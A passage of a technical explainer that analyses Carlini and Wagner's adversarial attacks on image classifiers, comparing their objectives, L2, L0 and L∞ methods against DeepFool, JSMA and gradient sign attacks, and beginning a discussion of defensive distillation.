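Clipped gradient descent evaluates $f$ on a clipped copy of the image and leaves the perturbation itself unclipped. It works with momentum, but it creates flat spots. Once a pixel has gone well above 1, small changes to it don't change the clipped copy, so the gradient of $f$ with respect to that pixel is zero and doesn't move it back into range.

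The third method changes the variable. The search runs over unrestricted numbers $w_i$, and each pixel of the perturbed image is

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the gradient depends on the pixel's brightness. A small change in $w_i$ changes a pixel of value $v$ by $2v(1-v)$ times as much, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.02 for one at 0.01. A fully black pixel, like most of the background in MNIST, would need $w_i = -\infty$. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by using a scale factor slightly above one half.

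### Choosing c

Carlini and Wagner tested how much the choice of $c$ matters by running the attack with $f_6$ on MNIST for values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the perturbations got larger as $c$ grew.

Carlini and Wagner use the smallest $c$ that produces the target class, which they find by a separate binary search for each image and target. They checked this heuristic against the best result over all values of $c$. Its perturbation was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

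To compare the objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 random instances, 20 steps of binary search over $c$, and 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. That makes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found solutions of the same quality as Adam but took longer.

### What the comparison found

Carlini and Wagner report three kinds of result for each objective. In the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong classes. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and report the result for the easiest one, and in the worst case they report the result for the hardest. They found that the objectives ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and published only the MNIST figures. The table gives the mean distance and the success rate in the average case.

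| Objective | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$, probability gap | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$, softplus of probability gap | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$, target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $f_5$, log of target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
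| $f_6$, logit gap | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$, softplus of logit gap | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

$f_2$ with the change of variables has the lowest mean in the table, 3.22, but it failed on 56% of the instances, and the mean covers only the successes. The failures are likely to be the hard instances, which need longer perturbations, so leaving them out lowers the mean. For example, if ten instances need distances of 1 through 10, an attack that solves all ten at exactly those distances has a mean of 5.5. A worse attack that solves only the four easiest, and overshoots each distance by 20%, has a lower mean of 3.0.

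Elsewhere in the $f_2$ row, the mean rises from 3.22 to 15.06 as the success rate rises from 44% to 74%. In the worst case, $f_2$ succeeded on 18% of instances with a mean of 2.93, while $f_6$ succeeded every time with a mean of 6.03. So the means are comparable only between objectives that always succeed, which are $f_1$, $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$.

Among those four, the logit gap ($f_6$) does best, but not by much. With the change of variables, the mean distortion for cross-entropy ($f_1$) is 25% higher than for $f_6$ in the average case, 27% higher in the best case and 29% higher in the worst. The means for $f_5$ and $f_7$ are within about 3% of $f_6$ in the average case. Carlini and Wagner report a factor of three between the best objective and the worst, and call cross-entropy the worst, but their figures don't support this. Differences that large appear only for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$,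 which also failed often, while cross-entropy never failed.

The large effect in this experiment is the difference between $f_2$ and $f_6$. Both functions compare the same two classes and differ only in that $f_2$ uses softmax probabilities and $f_6$ uses logits. Removing the softmax raises the success rate from 44% to 100%, which is strong evidence against using raw probabilities as an attack objective. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a probability, which removes most of this disadvantage.

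The distances in this comparison also seem to be on a different scale from those in the paper's main results. On MNIST, the finished L2 attack, which uses the logit gap, has mean distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the best, average and worst case. The comparison gives 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for $f_6$. Squaring the finished attack's distances gives 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, which are much closer to the figures for $f_6$. The finished attack minimises the squared distance, so the comparison may well report squared distances without labelling them. If so, the 25% disadvantage of $f_1$ is about 12% in actual distance.

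The choice among the three ways of handling pixels matters less than the choice of objective. For $f_6$, clipped descent gave distances about a fifth larger than the other two methods did, and projected descent was slightly better than the change of variables in the average case. Carlini and Wagner built the change of variables into their attack, although the table gives no reason to prefer it.

### Why one value of c may not last the whole search

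Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to how each objective's gradient changes along the path from the image to the adversarial example. A fixed $c$ works only if the misclassification term and the distance term keep roughly the same relative strength throughout. They took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows a logistic curve, nearly flat at the start and steep at the boundary.

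In a one-dimensional example, a two-class network scores the correct class 14 logits above the target, and each unit of perturbation $\delta$ reduces this lead by 2, so the decision boundary is at $\delta = 7$. The attacker minimises $\delta + c f(\delta)$. The first term rises by 1 per unit of $\delta$, so the search increases $\delta$ only while $c f(\delta)$ falls by more than 1 per unit.

| Objective | Slope at the image | Slope at the boundary |
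|---|---|---|
| $f_4$, target's probability | 0.0000017 | 0.5 |
| $f_6$, logit gap | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy of the target class, minimised | 2 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy of the correct class, maximised | 0.0000017 | 1 |

With the logit gap, any $c$ above 0.5 takes the search to the boundary. $f_6$ becomes zero there and no longer moves the search, so the minimum is at exactly 7 for any such $c$. With $f_4$, the search can't leave the image until $c$ exceeds about 600,000. With $c$ that large, the misclassification term is 300,000 times as strong as the distance term when the search nears the boundary.

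This excess is harmless in the one-dimensional example, because there is only one direction to move. An image has hundreds of dimensions, and a search with a huge $c$ moves in whichever direction reduces $f$ fastest, however much distance that adds. Carlini and Wagner call this behaviour overly greedy. It explains why large values of $c$ gave longer perturbations with $f_6$.

Carlini and Wagner's measurements show the same pattern, with an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ (about one millionth) near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. When they let $c$ range from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, $f_4$ required an average $c$ of $10^6$.

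Carlini and Wagner also apply the explanation to $f_1$, where it is much less convincing than for $f_4$. Between the image and the boundary, the slope of the target's cross-entropy falls from 2 to 1, while the slope of $f_4$ grows by a factor of 300,000. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient is still nearly that of a logit gap while the network is confident in a class other than the target. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) also prove this in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. The gradient vanishes only after the network has become confident in the target.

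The cross-entropy of the correct class does have a tiny slope at the start, so the explanation would hold if $f_1$ used that class. But an attack that only lowers the correct class's probability would tend to end in the same nearby class whatever the target was, so it would miss most randomly chosen targets. The reported $f_1$ reached its target every time, at a mean distance of 4.35 for random targets and 2.46 for the easiest ones, so the code must have used the target class.

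The measured gradient of $2^{-20}$ probably belongs to $f_4$, and the paper may have mislabelled it as the gradient of $f_1$. The passage starts out analysing $f_4$ but then writes $f_1$ in the inequalities. It also describes the gradient of $f_1$ as that of the target's probability, which is true of $f_4$.

The explanation also fits $f_2$ and $f_3$, although Carlini and Wagner don't apply it to them. Both depend on raw probabilities, so they start with a tiny gradient, and they had the lowest success rates. That makes three objectives with this problem, and they are the only ones that often failed.

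Cross-entropy has a milder weakness. In the example, its minimum is at the boundary only when $c$ is exactly 1. At $c = 0.6$ the search stops before the boundary, at 6.2, and at $c = 2$ it goes past it to 7.55. The attack therefore needs a precise value of $c$, which 20 steps of binary search should find.

Cross-entropy has a second drawback when there are more than two classes. Whatever the value of $c$, the exact minimum of the combined objective is the shortest perturbation that brings $f$ down to some level. The logit gap is zero at the decision boundary, but a level of cross-entropy only fixes the target's probability, which doesn't determine whether the target is the most likely class. The shortest perturbation that reaches a given probability is therefore not always the shortest one that reaches the target class.

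Neither effect is obviously large enough to explain the 25% difference. If $f_5$ was really $-\log(2p_t)$, its mean of 3.58 is the result for targeted cross-entropy, only 3% above the mean for the logit gap. The higher figure for $f_1$ would then come from some other difference in what the code computed. The printed formulas aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but they make it unsafe to cite the $f_1$ row as proof that cross-entropy is a much worse objective on an ordinary network. Rounding can completely stop an attack on cross-entropy when a network's softmax saturates, but this experiment did not include such networks.

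### The L2 attack

The finished attack combines the change of variables with a version of $f_6$. Given an image $x$ and a target $t$, it searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ is the lead, in logits, that the target class must reach before $f$ stops falling. In the first section's example, the image of a 7 has a logit of 9 for "7" and 6 for "1". If the target is 1, the gap is 3, so $f = 3$. If the logits after some steps are 7 for "7" and 7.5 for "1", the gap is −0.5. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is now zero and has no gradient, so only the distance term acts. It pulls the image back towards the original until the two classes are almost tied. With $\kappa = 5$, $f$ is −0.5, and its gradient still raises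 the logit for "1" relative to the logit for "7" until the 1 leads by 5 logits.

Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 when they measure robustness, since any higher value gives a larger perturbation than misclassification requires. Higher values are useful when an adversarial example must also fool another network.

The attack minimizes this objective for each value of $c$ it tries. Because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, the attack also repeats the search for $c$ from several random points near the image. It draws them uniformly from a ball whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far. In an early version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner report that restarts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average.

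The last step rounds each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255, as image files require. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation. If it does, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again. Carlini and Wagner say that this search never failed, and they measured their success rates on the rounded images. Earlier attacks made changes large enough that rounding hardly mattered.

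Carlini (2016), in the code *nn robust attacks*, asks users to supply the network without its softmax, so the attack works on logits, as in the paper. An adapted copy of the L2 code, Carlini's *l2 attack*, uses nine search steps for $c$ instead of the paper's 20, with 10,000 iterations per step. Its first guess for $c$ is 0.001, its confidence is 0, and it starts from the unperturbed image instead of from random points. The script *test attack* runs only 1,000 iterations per value of $c$.

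Nine search steps of 1,000 iterations each make 9,000 gradient steps, while the comparison of objectives used 200,000. The shorter run does almost as well on most images, since Adam got within 95% of its optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. On the others it may find a larger perturbation, so a result from "the Carlini-Wagner attack" is hard to interpret without the number of iterations and search steps.

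### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner compared the L2 attack with DeepFool, an earlier attack that also looks for a small L2 perturbation. DeepFool treats the network as linear, with a flat boundary between each pair of classes. It calculates the shortest step across the nearest boundary, takes it, and repeats from the new point until the network misclassifies the image. DeepFool is untargeted, so they compared it with the best case of their attack. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

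| Network | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 0.32 | 0.91 |

ImageNet is a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception v3 is a network that others had trained on it. To save time, Carlini and Wagner approximated the best case on ImageNet by trying 100 of the possible targets. Their attack's distances for randomly chosen targets were 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet.

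These are very small changes. An ImageNet picture for this network has 268,203 colour values, and changing one in forty of them by a single brightness level out of 255 gives a distance of 0.32. At that size, rounding can easily determine whether an attack works.

The CIFAR-10 figure is a mean over the first 1,000 test images, apparently including those the network already misclassified. In the best case, such an image needs no perturbation and counts as a distance of zero. The network is only 80% accurate, and if a fifth of the images were misclassified, the mean over the others was about 0.21. The ImageNet test used only images that its network had classified correctly.

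DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as long as those of Carlini and Wagner's best case on MNIST, 2.8 times on ImageNet and 5 times on CIFAR-10, so DeepFool had overestimated these networks' robustness by at least those factors. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the logit gap, because the best case runs a full search for every target, with many values of $c$, while DeepFool takes a few steps and stops at the first misclassification. Carlini and Wagner say their attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L∞ attacks but takes no more than a few minutes per image.

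The early version of the paper compares the L2 attack with the L-BFGS attack, using random targets. The mean distance fell from 3.24 with L-BFGS to 1.51 on MNIST, and from 3.13 to 0.31 on CIFAR-10, where L-BFGS also failed on 17% of images. The tenfold reduction on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the difference between cross-entropy and the logit gap in the test of objectives. That test used different networks, so the figures can't be subtracted from each other, but they suggest that the optimiser and the thoroughness of the search account for most of the reduction.

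### A later comparison of the losses

In 2020, Ozbulak and colleagues reached a more favourable view of cross-entropy. They generated 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each of four update rules, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and counted the iterations until the network first predicted the target. The first rule follows the gradient of cross-entropy, and the second follows only the signs of that gradient. The third raises the target's logit alone. The fourth, called the multi-target logit loss, combines the gradients of the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. They use it to represent Carlini and Wagner's loss with $\kappa = 20$.

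They ran the test twice. In the first run, they multiplied every rule's gradient by the same constant. In the second, they rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total under every rule.

| Update rule | Iterations, same multiplier | Iterations, same amount of change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Signs of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
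| Target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| Target's logit and strongest rival's | 126 | 95 |

The sign rule was fastest in the first run and slowest in the second. Taking signs makes every component of the gradient as large as the multiplier allows, so this rule took bigger steps in the first run. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that comparing losses with a shared multiplier can't show which is faster. With equal steps, cross-entropy needed the fewest iterations and the smallest total L2 perturbation.

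The second run is also biased. For a given sum of absolute changes, the Euclidean (L2) distance is shortest when the change is spread evenly over all pixels, and the sign rule spreads it evenly. The sign rule therefore moved a shorter L2 distance at each step, which partly explains its slowness.

Cross-entropy's lead over the logit rules is harder to explain. It should be faster than the third rule, because its gradient also lowers the logit of the currently predicted class, which the third rule ignores. This does not explain its lead over Carlini and Wagner's gap, which lowers the same logit. Ozbulak and colleagues' theorem also shows that the gap's gradient is almost identical to that of cross-entropy while the network is confident in its original answer. The difference between 55 and 95 iterations must therefore arise later on the path or from the way Ozbulak and colleagues implemented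 the gap. Their rule differs slightly from the loss in the L2 attack because it gives the two logit gradients separate multipliers, adjusted to keep the target's lead at 20, whereas the original loss weights them equally.

The test also has no distance term and no search for $c$. It measures how fast each loss's gradient reaches the target, while the 2016 experiment measured how close the best adversarial example was to the original image after 200,000 steps. A loss can reach the target quickly and still produce a slightly more distant adversarial example.

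Once the network gives the target a high probability, the gradient of cross-entropy approaches zero, and the attack can't raise the target's logit much further. The logit rules don't have this limit. In experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, the logits reached by the two cross-entropy rules levelled off. The limit doesn't affect an attack meant to find the nearest adversarial example, because that attack stops at the boundary. It does affect an attack with a large $\kappa$, so the logit gap has an advantage there.

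They also timed the four rules and found that the logit gap took only about 3% longer to compute than the fastest, so they attribute the slowness of Carlini and Wagner's attack to its long search, not its loss. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, calls the attack the state of the art for small L2 perturbations but finds that it needs too many iterations to be practical for training a network on adversarial examples.

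## Carlini and Wagner's attacks for the L0 and L∞ norms

The L2 attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times the clipped logit gap $f$. Carlini and Wagner keep $f$ for their L0 and L∞ attacks because it depends only on the logits, so its value and gradient are the same whichever norm measures the perturbation. Squared L2 distance has the gradient $2\delta$, so minimising it pulls every changed pixel back towards its original value, with the strongest pull on the largest changes. The other two norms give gradient descent much less useful information, so the size term has to change.

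### Freezing pixels

The L0 norm counts changed pixels. If an attack has changed a pixel by 0.3, reducing the change to 0.29 or to 0.01 leaves the count as it was, and the count falls only when the change reaches exactly zero. The norm's gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, and a penalty on the norm never pulls a pixel back. Carlini and Wagner leave the norm out of the objective and use repeated runs of the L2 attack to find out which pixels can stay unchanged:

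1. Run the L2 attack on an allowed set of pixels, which at first contains the whole image.
2. At the adversarial image this produces, multiply each pixel's change $\delta_i$ by $g_i$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering $f$.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Repeat from the last solution until the L2 attack fails, then return the last adversarial image.

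Suppose the target class trails by 2 logits, and raising three pixels by $a$, $b$ and $d$ changes the gap to $2 - 3a - 2b - d$. The shortest L2 perturbation that closes the gap is (0.43, 0.29, 0.14), with a length of 0.53. The pixels contribute 1.29, 0.57 and 0.14 logits, so the attack freezes the third, which contributes least. The next run changes the remaining pixels by 0.46 and 0.31, and the attack freezes the second. The first pixel must now rise by 0.67 on its own. If it started at 0.33 or below, it can, and the attack ends with one changed pixel. Otherwise the run fails and the attack returns the two-pixel solution. Going from three changed pixels to one increases the L2 length from 0.53 to 0.67, which doesn't matter under L0.

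In this example, ranking the pixels by the size of their changes alone would give the same order, because the L2 solution makes each change proportional to the pixel's slope. The rankings differ when a pixel reaches the limit of its range. A pixel with a slope of 10 that can rise by only 0.1 contributes 1 logit, while a pixel with a slope of 2 that rises by 0.3 contributes 0.6, despite its larger change. Carlini and Wagner report that freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

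Their printed rule has a sign problem. It selects the pixel with the lowest $g_i\delta_i$, but this product is negative when a change usefully lowers $f$, so the lowest value belongs to the most useful pixel. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, avoids this by multiplying absolute values. However, that code uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, and computes it at an image where $f$ has already reached zero. The clipped gap is flat there, so the score seems to come from the distance term alone and mostly reflects how far each pixel has moved. The published code may therefore rank pixels differently from the method in the paper.

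To choose $c$, the attack starts with a very low value, such as $10^{-4}$, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. Starting each run from the previous solution saves most of the computation, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this makes the L0 attack about as fast as the L2 attack run from a single starting point, but it is much slower on ImageNet. The code saves more time by freezing several pixels per round, up to nine when all 784 pixels of a digit have changed and only one when eleven or fewer pixels have changed. It also ends each run at the first success instead of looking for the shortest perturbation.

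The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it cannot correct an early mistake. Carlini and Wagner therefore call the final set of pixels minimal but possibly not minimum, since a different set might be smaller.

### JSMA adds pixels instead

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an earlier L0 attack from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), works in the opposite direction. It starts with the unchanged image and alters more pixels until the network outputs the target class. It uses the derivatives of the network's outputs, rather than of the training loss, with respect to the pixels. On an MNIST network, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

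At each step JSMA considers every pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ and computes two sums, here written with logits:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\;\sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pair's effect on the target class, and $\beta$ is its combined effect on all the other classes. JSMA keeps the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, chooses the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$, and sets both pixels to an extreme value, fully black or fully white. It uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. For example, a pixel with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ fails the second condition, and one with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$ fails the first, but together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, which meets both.

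An image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. For the ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step of JSMA would take $2^{36}$ operations, so they could not run it. Without the search over pairs, its success rate fell sharply.

Carlini and Wagner distinguish two versions of JSMA. JSMA-Z differentiates the logits, as in the formulas above. The original MNIST experiments used this version because derivatives taken through the softmax were extreme and gave poorer saliency maps. JSMA-F, which JSMA's designers later used against distilled networks, differentiates the softmax probabilities instead.

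Probabilities add up to one, so whatever changing a pair of pixels adds to the target's probability is taken from the other classes, and $\beta = -\alpha$ exactly. This makes the second test redundant, and JSMA-F picks the pair that raises the target's probability fastest. The gradient of $\log p_t$ is the gradient of $p_t$ divided by $p_t$, so it ranks the pairs in the same order. In exact arithmetic, JSMA-F is therefore a targeted training-loss attack that changes two pixels at a time.

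JSMA-Z uses neither the training loss nor the logit margin. The margin compares the target's logit only with the largest other logit, whereas $\beta$ counts every other class equally. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA-Z won't use that pixel, even if the least likely class's logit would still be too low to affect the prediction.

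### Penalising every large change

Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising $c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$ directly for the L∞ attack. This gave very poor results because the L∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so its gradient is zero for every pixel but one.

An example with two pixels shows why. Suppose that changing either pixel moves the image toward the target class, and that at each step the misclassification term raises both changes by 0.01 while the L∞ term lowers the larger one by 0.02. If the changes start at 0.50 and 0.49, the first falls to 0.49 and the second rises to 0.50. They swap back on the next step, so the largest change stays at 0.50, although lowering both together would reduce it. In a full image, the L∞ term lowers only one pixel's change per step, and hundreds of others can keep growing.

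Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.45$ and the same step sizes, the penalty lowers both pixels by 0.02 while the misclassification term raises them by 0.01. They go from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.48) and keep shrinking until they get close to the threshold.

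The paper prints $\delta_i - \tau$ without absolute values. Taken as printed, the formula would never penalise a darkened pixel, because its $\delta_i$ is negative, even if the attack turned it from white to black. *attack_cw.py*, a later implementation that lists Carlini's code as its reference, subtracts $\tau$ from the absolute change. Only this reading matches the L∞ norm that the attack is meant to minimise.

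The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, where the penalty is always zero because no pixel can change by more than 1, so the first run looks for any adversarial image. If every change in the solution is below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise, it stops. It chooses $c$ by doubling, as in the L0 attack. Reaching a threshold of 0.16 takes 18 reductions, and reaching 0.013 takes 42. Since each threshold is 10% below the one before, the attack can return a distance up to 11% above the minimum, even if every run works perfectly.

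Implementations differ in ways that can affect the result. *attack_cw.py* lowers $\tau$ to the largest remaining change, then multiplies it by 0.9, and stops once $\tau$ reaches 1/256. It repeatedly multiplies $c$ by ten until the attack succeeds, then bisects. Hyperion, another library with a version of this attack, averages the excess across the input values instead of summing it. For a 784-pixel digit image, this gives the same $c$ 784 times as much weight relative to the penalty.

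### Distances by norm

Carlini and Wagner used the same networks, test images and choices of target as in their L2 experiments. On average, the L0 attacks changed the following numbers of pixels.

| Network and target | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, average | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, worst case | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
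| CIFAR-10, average | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, worst case | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every attack in the table always succeeded, except JSMA-Z, which failed on 2% of the worst cases on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the fewest pixels in every comparison. As the target got harder, its advantage over the better version of JSMA grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3 on MNIST, and from 3.4 to 6.3 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner claim improvements of 2 to 10 times over the best earlier attacks for L0 and L2 together, but under L0 a factor of 10 appears only against JSMA-F on CIFAR-10, where JSMA-Z did better than JSMA-F.

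The CIFAR-10 figures are easy to misread because JSMA counts each colour channel as a separate change, while Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its channels change. They say they relaxed their own rule to make the comparison fair, but they don't state in the table which count they used.

On ImageNet, their L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels in the untargeted case, 410 for random targets and 5,200 for the least likely class. Random targets needed 0.5% of the pixels, compared with 2% on MNIST, which fits the paper's emphasis that these are small fractions of a much larger image. The least likely class needed 5.8%, more than the 4.2% of MNIST's worst case.

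For L∞, Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the fast gradient sign method and iterative gradient sign, which repeats the signed step within the budget much as PGD does. Both attack the training loss within a fixed budget, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which each worked. The table gives the mean distance, with the success rate where it was below 100%.

| Network and target | Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | Iterative gradient sign | Fast gradient sign |
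|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, average | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| MNIST, worst case | 0.23 | 0.26 | none (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99%) |
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
| CIFAR-10, worst case | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, average | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
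| ImageNet, least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | none (0%) |

The abstract describes the new attacks as often much more effective than earlier ones "and never worse". The success rates support this, but in the best case on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found closer adversarial examples, and the mean distance for Carlini and Wagner's attack was 18% larger. The 10% steps in $\tau$ could explain only part of that difference. Elsewhere the paper describes its L∞ results more cautiously, as comparable in quality to earlier work with a higher success rate. The success rate is higher than that of iterative gradient sign only on ImageNet, by one or two points.

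Several of these distances are close to the smallest change an image file can store, which is one brightness level, or 1/255 ≈ 0.0039. The three-way tie in the untargeted ImageNet case occurs because no attack can score below this on an image that it has to change. On CIFAR-10, the average-case difference between 0.013 and 0.014 is a quarter of a level. The ImageNet distances also contradict the paper's claim that the attack can produce any chosen label there by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Such a flip changes a pixel by one level, but the mean distances were about 1.5 levels for random targets and 2.6 for the least likely class.

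The near-tie on the small images is expected because targeted cross-entropy and a logit gap have nearly the same gradient on a confident network. Signed steps also suit the L∞ norm because they move every pixel by the same amount, while Carlini and Wagner's attack has to use a penalty to approach such a perturbation.

Iterative gradient sign fell behind Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack on ImageNet's harder targets, where its mean distance was three times as large. Carlini and Wagner attribute earlier attacks' weaker results on harder tasks to the complexity of the model. The step size may also have contributed, because they fixed it at 1/256, about one brightness level, which is coarse when a change of two or three levels is enough. But the same step size did well on CIFAR-10, where the distances were just as small.

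### What changed besides the loss

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the loss, the norm and the saliency map (any rule that uses the network's derivatives to rank pixels) as separate parts of an attack. Recombining parts of known attacks gave 576 attacks, and their performance depended heavily on the data, the model's robustness and the threat model. By this scheme, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack differ in much more than their use of the logits. JSMA adds pixels to the set it changes and makes them black or white, while Carlini and Wagner's attack removes pixels from its set and optimises the values of those that remain.

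The two versions of JSMA offer a more controlled comparison, since they differ only in whether they differentiate logits or probabilities. Logits did better on CIFAR-10 and probabilities did better on MNIST, so removing the softmax is not an improvement in itself. It also matters which logits the attack compares. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) weighted JSMA's saliency maps by the network's output probabilities and the input's pixel values, so that an unlikely class no longer counts as much as a likely one. Its variants were sometimes competitive with Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, and on CIFAR-10 they ran more than 50 times faster. Part of JSMA's deficit therefore came from how it scored pixels, and an attack can make up that part without adopting Carlini and Wagner's loss or their shrinking set.

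The two gradient sign methods use the same loss, so comparing their L∞ results shows how much the optimiser matters. In the average case on CIFAR-10, replacing one signed step with many raised the success rate from 51% to 100% and halved the mean distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss, optimiser and control of size, reduced the distance by a further 7% compared with iterative gradient sign. On ImageNet's least likely targets, it reduced the mean from 0.03 to 0.01. Carlini and Wagner did not report iterative gradient sign with the logit gap as its loss, so their results can't show how much of that reduction came from the loss.

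## Defensive distillation, the defence that the logit attacks broke

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks with defensive distillation in mind. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed this training method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and changed accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence less than a year later. Researchers still disagree about which feature of the new attacks made them succeed.

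### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network classifies the training images, and a smaller one learns to reproduce its probabilities. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture, because they wanted robustness and not a smaller network. Their method uses a softmax with an extra constant $T$, called the temperature:

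$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. For the image of a 7 in the first section, the probability of "7" is 0.946 at $T = 1$ but only 0.19 at $T = 10$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
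2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same $T$ and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. Soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, so the second network is less likely to become overconfident about any one of them. A high temperature also makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels, because for fixed logits the derivative of each probability contains a factor of $1/T$. They suggested that training stores this lower sensitivity in the weights, so it remains when $T$ is set back to 1, but acknowledged that this step needed further analysis.

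The weak point is the assumption that the logits stay fixed. Training at temperature $T$ minimises a cross-entropy that depends on the logits $z$ only through $z/T$, so a network can reach the same loss as an ordinary one by making its logits $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that this is roughly what happens. On MNIST, the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. The division by $T$ offsets the larger logits during training, but not once the temperature returns to 1.

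In the example of the 7, multiplying the logits by 100 would leave the answer and the decision boundary unchanged. But it would reduce the probability of "1" from 0.047 to $e^{-300}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

### What the first tests measured

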